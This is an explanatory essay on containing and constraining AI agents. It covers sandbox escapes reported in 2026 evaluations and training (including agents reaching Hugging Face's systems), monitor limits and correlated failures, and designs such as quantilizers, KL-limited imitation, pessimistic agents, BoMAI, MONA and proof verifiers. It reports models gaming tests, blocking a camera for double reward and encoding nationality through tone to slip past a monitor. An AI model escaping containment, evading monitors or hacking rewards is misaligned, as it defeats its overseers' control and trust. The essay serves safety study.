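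Containment also lets people observe an agent while its failures do less harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access after adding more monitoring. If OpenAI had released the model directly to the public, customers would have discovered the failures. A trial like this is weaker evidence if the agent can tell it is in a trial, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

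Finally, a barrier can limit the damage when the first line of defence has failed without anybody noticing.

### A fixed barrier against a stronger agent

How long a barrier keeps working depends on how quickly agents get better at breaking through barriers. Some of the best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. Escaping a sandbox is a different task, but it takes much the same skills, because a sandbox for a useful agent also consists of computers, accounts and network rules.

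One of AISI's simulations, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported new AISI results in which Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, after failing in April.

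Ten attempts is a small sample. If the model's true success rate had been a little under one half both times, a gap at least as large as that between 3 and 6 would still occur by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change from no completions by any earlier model to several by two different models.

A barrier can look solid until shortly before it fails, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps, and the agent completes each one with probability p and stops at its first failure. The attack then succeeds with probability p^32.

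| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.4% |
| 96.3% | 18 | 30% |
| 98.4% | 25 | 60% |

Improving from 90% to about 96% per step makes an agent roughly nine times as likely to complete every step. At 90%, a tester who made ten attempts would have a 71% chance of seeing no successes, and might well approve the barrier. The average number of steps completed would have been a better warning. Real steps vary in difficulty and real agents can retry, so the table shows the general pattern but doesn't predict any particular model's results.

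A barrier that contains a model may fail if the same model is given more computing power. AISI gave each attempt a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

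The pace of improvement is also too unsteady to plan around. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two new models then substantially exceeded both trends. If the firm reviewed a barrier once a year, agents could complete tasks nearly three times as long by the next review with a doubling time of 8 months, and almost six times as long with 4.7 months.

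### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

AI agents have got past their barriers during both testing and training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anthropic revealed that Claude models had breached three companies during testing, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI disclosed in a statement that another of its models reached the Internet during training on 20 September, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

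Containment can fail because operators set a barrier up wrongly, so the agent never faces the one they intended, or because the agent defeats a barrier that is in place as intended. OpenAI attributed the September case to a misconfiguration, and Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's evaluations had been misconfigured too. The Hugging Face case is more disputed. OpenAI takes it as proof, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Coder's chief executive replies in TechRadar that many sandboxes are badly built, and that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one.

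He may be right about that sandbox, but keeping sandboxes well configured is hard. An OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom said that thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments, which need many different tools and resources. If a company runs 1,000 environments and each has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A weak agent might work in a flawed environment for years without noticing the mistake. A stronger agent is more likely to find it, so operators' mistakes become more dangerous as agents become more capable, even if every properly built barrier holds.

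OpenAI's monitoring offers some evidence that a second defence can detect a breach when the first defence fails. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

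The replay is the weaker of these two results because OpenAI built the new system after it knew what had happened, and the recorded agents could not react to a monitor that did not exist at the time. The September result came from a live test, but up to 18 minutes still passed before a person looked at the alert. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and has since built a control that stops a research job's further outputs within 35 seconds of an order.

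### When two layers fail together

A firm with two layers of defence naturally hopes that the second will hold whenever the first fails. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails})$$

Suppose the storage firm has a sandbox and a monitor, and each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, the monitor fails in 1% of the runs where the sandbox fails, so both fail in 0.01% of all runs. Now suppose both fail at the same level of capability, and the planner reaches that level in 1% of runs. The monitor then fails whenever the sandbox does, so both fail in 1% of runs and the monitor adds no protection.

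The difference remains as the planner improves and reaches that level more often.

| Runs in which each layer fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if they share a capability level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

To find out which column applies, the firm has to run strong agents against all the layers together and count how often the layers fail in the same run. Testing each layer separately isn't enough, because each fails equally often in both columns. If the layers fail together as rarely as once in 10,000 runs, the firm would need tens of thousands of runs to measure that rate well.

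Some containment layers used in practice are likely to fail together, because the models best at escaping a sandbox may also be the hardest to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's reasoning and actions, so they work less well when the reasoning doesn't reveal what the model is about to do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

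Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. This would help with the problem of the fixed barrier, because the defence would improve along with the agents. But a defender and an attacker built from the same model may overlook the same gap. A firm gets more protection from a second layer that fails for a different reason, such as an offline backup kept in a safe.

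### OpenAI's proposed safety cases

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. On 28 September the company published guidelines for when this training should go ahead.

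OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

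OpenAI's guidelines combine containment with alignment training and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI treats training as the first line of defence. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested. For containment, they should repeatedly use versions of the model saved partway through training to attack their own sandboxes and the surrounding infrastructure, after analysing whether this is safe. They should test every service that the model could touch, and keep records of its activity that nobody can alter. Monitoring should catch nearly all harmful actions, alert a person on call, and pause the run automatically if necessary.

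Testing the barrier against saved versions of the model addresses the weakness of a fixed barrier, because the attacker in the test gets stronger as training proceeds. That attacker will still lag slightly behind the model that the barrier has to contain next. The test also assumes that the model uses its full ability to find gaps.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes proposed OpenAI guidelines under which several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a model that employees or customers are already using.

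OpenAI went further in October and said it would train frontier models without access to the live Internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models instead use a stored, indexed collection of web pages, and that training resumed on 1 October. According to InfoCom, Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

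These measures are expensive. OpenAI's tighter security caused significant costs and delays to its research, and Help Net Security puts the extra computing for monitoring at about 20% of the model use being monitored. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued before the October announcement that disconnecting data centres would practically mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone.

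By November, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out of its research systems. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Containment is loosest once the model is in use, when it needs wider access and can affect the most people. OpenAI then depends more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

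InfoCom reported on 1 December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They did not say who would enforce the limits.

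OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and partly on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. If the other evaluations didn't reflect them either, a model could stay below a limit even though longer reasoning at run time made it much better at finding gaps in its sandbox.

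## Changing the decision rule: how hard and how far ahead the agent optimises

Every barrier described so far leaves the storage planner free to choose its top-ranked plan. A designer can instead change how the planner chooses, by making it optimise less hard or limiting how far ahead it optimises.

### Picking at random from the best plans

MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that optimises less hard. Her motivating case, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function does not account for whether the agent causes a crash.

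A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P, a source of plans that people already trust, such as the plans the firm's own staff would draw up. It ranks these plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to P. Leaving aside ties at the cut-off, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers in its definition, the chance of picking plan x is

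$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Let c(x) be the true cost of plan x, which is never negative and which nobody needs to have written down. Then

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{P(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_x P(x)\,c(x)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the trusted plans cause a disaster once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000.

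This derivation doesn't involve computing power. Suppose the storage planner becomes a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and draws 100,000 candidates, of which about ten delete the backups. All ten rank at the top, but the planner picks at random among the best thousand, so it deletes the backups about 1% of the time. The old planner was almost certain to delete them with that many candidates. With a million candidates, about 100 of the best 10,000 delete the backups, so the quantilizer's risk is still about 1%.

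The firm can still make the planner dangerous by lowering q. The table uses the same invented numbers as before.

| q | Chance of deleting the backups | Average true worth of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | €5,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | €10,400 |
| 0.01 | 1% | €1,800 |
| 0.001 | 10% | −€89,200 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −€1,000,000 |

The best setting here is about 0.13, but the firm could calculate that only if it already knew what losing the backups would cost. If it knew that, it could have put the cost in the objective.

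If designers know only that plans drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, no other rule gets more utility than the quantilizer with the same guaranteed limit on expected harm. Any plan might be the disastrous one, so a rule that guarantees this limit however harmful each plan turns out to be can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer makes the highest-ranked plans exactly 1/q times as likely.

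### Where the bound weakens

The bound covers one choice. Suppose that losing the backups takes three actions: silencing an alert, shortening a retention setting and running a clean-up script. Staff do each of these in one case out of 100, for unrelated reasons, so all three coincide one time in a million. A planner that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.01 may find that the harmful action fills the top 1% every time, and then it takes all three for certain. Over T steps the factor can reach

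$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

which is a million here. The firm can avoid this by drawing whole three-action plans from the base distribution and quantilizing once, which brings the risk back to one in 10,000. It then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans, which is harder to get as plans grow longer.

The base distribution must also be safe. Demski and Garrabrant compare a quantilizer to someone picking an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten one in it, and ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The storage planner's own generator would be a poor source, because the bound holds when the search gets longer but not when the agent's proposals change. If retraining raises the share of backup-deleting candidates to one in 100, as in the earlier example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 deletes the backups every time.

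Human behaviour is a more promising source. *When to use quantilization* argues that teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function, but they should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. The harms missing from the reward function would then be ones that people rarely cause.

The bound also limits good plans as strictly as bad ones. If one staff plan in a million would halve the storage bill, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most one time in 10,000. It can pick one reliably only if q is about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a million times the base cost. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers as a practical safeguard for roughly this reason, arguing that restricting the agent's planning everywhere significantly reduces its performance. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according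 to a reply in the comments on a Forethought newsletter.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related technique on robots, using models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A scorer rated 75 candidate movements, and the robot chose among them at random, with better odds for higher scores. Without this selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. A moderate preference for high scores raised that by about 8 to 9 percentage points, while a very weak preference lost most of the gain. When the preference was too strong, the robot chose movements that the scorer had overrated. No single setting was best for both safe completion and violations under every kind of scoring error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

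### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models use a softer version of the same idea. They train a model by reinforcement learning but charge it for moving away from a base model that predicts human text. The charge is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour would give an observer, on average, that the agent and not the base model was acting. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. If R is the reward, π₀ the base model and λ the price of a nat, the objective and its solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, are

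$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi[R] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

The trained model's output probabilities are the base model's, shifted towards outputs with higher reward. An output that the base model would never produce stays impossible, however high its reward.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. A limit of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 times.

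The base model only imitates the trusted person, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the difference can undo this protection. Suppose the firm's administrator would never delete the backups, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives deletion a one-in-a-million chance. An agent that also deletes them one time in a million has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the administrator.

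Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses AIXI's weighting of programs by length, known as the universal prior. For any program that predicts the administrator well, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts whatever maximises reward. Both programs fit all data from before the event equally well, so if the second is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the first one's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward, and the switch adds only about Δ bits to its divergence from the imitator. For Δ = 20, that is 13.9 nats.

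More training data hardly helps. Some simple events will already have occurred in the added data, so the simplest unprecedented event takes a longer program to describe. But the length of that program grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Nobody can run an imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played both teacher and student in a conversation, and they used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to draw positive-sounding replies from the student. They capped the teacher's divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

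The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence brings a steady reward. The teacher with a 20-nat limit used much of it early on to start the silence, and continuing the silence then used almost none. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, rated the 20-nat teacher's conversations better than the untrained teacher's in only 11.3% of pairs, and the 10-nat teacher's in 15.3%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps silent while a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher had moved further from human behaviour than its 10-nat limit suggests.

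The experiment is small, with three usable runs at each budget, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. It also leaves one step of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward. But it shows that a model can exploit its imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a small average divergence per word is not reassuring.

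Quantilizers have the same problem whenever their base distribution is a learned imitator. The factor 1/q still holds, but it multiplies the imitator's rate of disasters rather than the administrator's. The firm might tolerate that at q = 0.01, but strong performance needs budgets closer to those in the experiment, where 20 nats corresponds to a q of about one in 485 million.

### Pessimistic agents

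The longer program in that theorem does harm because the imitator gives it some weight and the agent is free to exploit it. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that treats such hypotheses, when it has not ruled them out, as a reason to hold back.

The agent has many world models and assigns a probability to each. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then judges every policy by the worst result any of these models predicts. It follows the policy whose worst result is best.

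Suppose the storage planner has three models of some old snapshots. In the first, with probability 70%, the snapshots are redundant. In the second, with 20%, they are redundant but slow to delete. In the third, with 8%, they are the only copies of some files. At β = 0.8 the first two models have enough combined probability, and the planner may delete the snapshots. At β = 0.95 it has to include the third, and it rates deletion very badly.

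An agent this cautious would never learn much, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one guess about how the mentor behaves, and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. It defers if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case reward is zero whatever it does.

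Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes something that has not happened before, unless the mentor does it first. Call the event E. Let μ be the true world model, w(μ) the agent's initial belief in it, and μ_E a copy of μ in which the reward drops to zero forever once E happens. The copy starts with c_E times the weight of the original. Until E happens the two models predict exactly the same things, so evidence never separates them. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models the agent consults, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks something else or asks the mentor. The chance that it ever breaks this rule is at most

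$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The designers don't need to know what E is or be able to recognise it. If the mentor would never destroy the backups by some route nobody has thought of, the agent probably won't either.

This guarantee requires a very pessimistic agent. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, β has to be 0.9999999 to keep the risk to 1%. Letting a mentor choose the actions for a period beforehand would raise the agent's belief in the true model, so β could be lower. Events that take a long program to describe have a smaller c_E, so for any given β the bound is weaker for complicated catastrophes than for simple ones.

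The rule also blocks good events that have no precedent, because the agent cannot tell them from bad ones. Still, in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice as much reward, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. These results hold in the limit, with no estimate of how long the agent takes to approach it.

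Nobody can compute the agent except with very simple sets of models. The guarantee applies to the ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A weaker approximation that considers only a few models may drop the one that would have stopped it, so the worry here is too little computing power, whereas usually it is too much.

Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to fix the imitator. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If three plausible models put the chance that the administrator deletes the backups at 0.2, 0.1 and zero, the imitator uses zero. With high probability, the plausible models include the true one, and if they do, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person. They have not tested this, because nobody knows how to approximate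 such an imitator well. An ensemble of models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using one where a catastrophe is possible.

### Ending the reward when the box opens

The agents described so far optimise less hard or more cautiously. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design that instead limits how far ahead the agent's reward extends.

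BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to leave ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps get zero reward. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for that episode are fixed, so taking over the outside world wouldn't increase them.

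The safety argument depends on both the box and the altered objective. Without a box, even an agent that cares only about the next hour could use that hour to seize the channel that supplies its reward. A boxed agent with an ordinary long-term objective would gain by persuading the operator to leave and do something that raised the agent's reward next week. In terms of the omnipotence test, BoMAI could learn every fact about the outside world and still have no reason to influence it. But the argument would fail if BoMAI suddenly became able to get through the walls during an episode.

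A subtler difficulty is that BoMAI could learn the wrong definition of reward and act on it. It learns its world model from experience, starting from an enormous range of programs. One program might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number the computer later holds in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both fit all the past data perfectly. But an agent that believes the second could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process, once outside the room, that alters the stored number.

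Evidence can't remove this hypothesis, so the design tries to give it a low starting weight. A world model may use unlimited memory between episodes, but only ℓ cells during one. Its starting weight is proportional to b^ℓ, where b is between 0 and 1. An accurate model has to represent the room to predict rewards during an episode. A model in which those rewards depend on what happens outside also has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, which should take more cells. If it needs 20 more and b is one half, its starting weight is about a millionth of the accurate model's, other things being equal.

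The theorem rests on two assumptions. The true environment and the true behaviour of a human mentor, who guides the agent's early exploration, must be among the possibilities it considers. And any sufficiently accurate model that ties an episode's rewards to outside consequences of its actions must use more memory than the true model does. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The model that BoMAI considers most probable eventually becomes accurate about the results of what BoMAI actually does.
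2. By the second assumption, any harmful model this accurate needs more memory than the true one.
3. If b is small enough, then with high probability the most probable model eventually uses no more memory than the true one.
4. From that point on, the most probable model can't be harmful.

The probability that this happens approaches one as b approaches zero. BoMAI also eventually earns at least as much reward as its human mentor.

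The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at agents that performed above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks and found that those in larger environments used more memory, which they offer as a proof of concept. The theorem also does not establish when BoMAI becomes safe. They expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they have not proved this.

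The online post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* presented an earlier version of the design, with different starting weights. In the comments, Wei Dai raised a stranger kind of harmful hypothesis, a short program that simulates aliens who predict the agent's data accurately. The aliens could be right for years and then change their predictions at an important moment. Such a program loses some of its weight with every wrong prediction, so it can't mislead the agent forever, but a single wrong prediction might be enough to cause harm.

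Paul Christiano made a similar point against the theorem. He argued that a bad model can influence the agent's actions only by predicting something that the true model doesn't. The bad model loses weight each time, so the agent can make only finitely many such mistakes, and a theorem about its behaviour in the limit hardly needs to treat memory specially. Michael Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't depend on the agent first trying the dangerous behaviour. Christiano wasn't convinced that the proof achieved this, since many things besides memory could cause the same problem. He seems right that the theorem is weaker than the intuition behind it, because a designer needs to know that the first thousand episodes are safe, and a limit theorem doesn't guarantee that.

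The discussion also raised doubts about how useful BoMAI's answers would be. Dai pointed out that if an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment, BoMAI will answer "no" even when the truth is "yes", because its rewards would stop if the operator left. More generally, it gives answers that look good to the operator. Christiano expected that anyone relying on such answers in a world full of less restricted AI advisers would soon fall behind. Cohen replied that once the agent has no goals outside the room, people can safely experiment with ways to get better answers.

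### Short-sighted training in practice

BoMAI will never run, but researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a trainable relative of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the reward it brings now plus all the discounted rewards that follow. MONA counts only two terms:

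$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones made up of steps that the overseer expects to be useful. It has no incentive to set up a future reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

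In the first of three experiments, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, earning reward when the code passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on good tests that it never saw. Farquhar and colleagues repeated both methods with ten random seeds. They had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they think this affected what it learned.

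In the second test, run with five seeds, the model had to summarise each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The test was designed so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and under both methods the model learned to avoid mentioning it, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1.

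The ordinarily trained model nevertheless scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For two applicants with identical finances, one Welsh and one English, it described the English applicant's figures more doubtfully, then turned that applicant down. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

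The third test was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can collect the reward twice. Agents trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera, but MONA agents didn't. Noise in the overseer's approval made a fully short-sighted agent less reliable, but for each noise level the researchers found a somewhat longer horizon that restored good performance without the cheating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between the two kinds of training in this grid and began to test approval that is itself learned.

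These are toy settings with two steps or a few boxes, built so that cheating would be rewarded. They show that the mechanism works when cheating takes several steps, but not how much ability an agent would lose under MONA on long, realistic tasks. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it will lose some, since an overseer would not have approved the move that astonished experts in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought the risks were then too limited to justify it. That was a year and a half before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours this kind of limit over quantilizers because it leaves short-term performance intact.

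Approval has to rest on whether a step looks good in advance, because the protection disappears if approval depends on what happens afterward. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of a summary with the result that a frozen copy of the model got from it. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to it.

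MONA also does not prevent a cheat that fits into one step, such as code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The agent still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. Designers therefore have to limit each step to what the overseer can judge accurately.

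## Building an agent from a suggester and a verifier

As an agent becomes more capable, it will propose plans that an overseer like MONA's can't judge just by looking at them. The agent's designers could instead require it to prove that each plan is acceptable, because a short program can check even a very long proof line by line.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, MIRI, May 2014) describes an agent that works like this. Most of the paper concerns agents that rewrite themselves, but the design is just as useful for agents that don't.

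### The construction

The agent makes a single observation, o, and then takes a single action, a, which can be a whole plan. Its designers provide four things beforehand:

1. A fallback policy, which gives a default action, fallback(o), for every observation.
2. A formal theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof. Fallenstein and Soares give ZFC as an example, the usual version of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory.
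3. A definition, in the language of T, of EU(o, a), the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. This definition contains the agent's goals and essentially its whole world model.
4. A suggester, which reads o and returns either an error or an action a with a proof in T of the target theorem:

$$EU(o, a) \;\ge\; EU(o, \text{fallback}(o))$$

The agent then follows a short algorithm:

1. Run the suggester on o.
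2. If it returns an action and a proof, check that every line of the proof follows by the rules of T and that the last line is the target theorem for this o and this a.
3. If the proof passes, take a.
4. If it fails, or the suggester returned an error, take fallback(o).

In practice the designers would also set a time limit and treat an overrun as an error.

The agent never has to calculate an expected utility, because a proof can show that a plan is an improvement without measuring how good the outcome is. Suppose a plan moves the 2019 invoices to a disk that is just as reliable and costs half as much. To calculate the plan's expected utility, the agent might have to forecast the firm's whole future. A proof only has to show that the future with the move is the same as the future without it, apart from the lower bill.

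### Why the agent does at least as well as its fallback

The agent's action can come about in only two ways. If the verifier rejected the proposal or never received one, the agent took the fallback action, so it did exactly as well as the fallback. If the verifier accepted the proposal, T proves that the chosen action has at least the expected utility of the fallback action. Provided that whatever T proves is true, the agent again did at least as well. In both cases,

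$$EU(o, \text{agent}(o)) \;\ge\; EU(o, \text{fallback}(o))$$

This argument rests on three assumptions:

- T is sound, so it proves only true statements.
- EU is correctly defined.
- The checker is correctly built, so it accepts only valid proofs.

The safety argument assumes nothing about the suggester's intelligence or honesty. T, EU and the fallback determine which pairs of action and proof the verifier will accept, and the argument covers every such pair. A stronger suggester can find more of these pairs, but it can't make the verifier accept any others. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, prove a general version of this for any system in which a proposer supplies candidates and a program checks them. The proposer affects only which candidates the program checks and in what order, so an acceptance is equally reliable whether the candidate came from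 a blind search or from a model trained on every existing proof.

The quantilizer's guarantee survived a longer search but failed when retraining changed the source of the plans. Here the guarantee still holds if the designers retrain the suggester, replace it or run it on a thousand times as many processors. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports an interview with Ramana Kumar, who worked on building such an agent and described a similar aim. He wanted a method that keeps working as the agent becomes more capable, and he thought much of this problem did not depend on what "safe" means.

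The first assumption is probably the least worrying. If ZFC contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement, and a suggester that found the contradiction could get any plan accepted. Mathematicians have relied on ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. Kang and Kim show that for some statements we only need to assume that T has no contradictions, which is weaker than assuming that everything it proves is true. Their argument works whenever a finite calculation would expose a false statement. T can reproduce that calculation, so if it proved the false statement, it would also prove the opposite and contradict itself. The target theorem qualifies if a computer could work out both expected utilities to any desired accuracy.

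But T can't prove that it is free of contradictions, so this trust has to come from outside T. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implemented the principle "if a statement is provable, it is true" in a theorem prover, but had to assume that a large cardinal exists, a kind of infinite set bigger than any the usual axioms guarantee.

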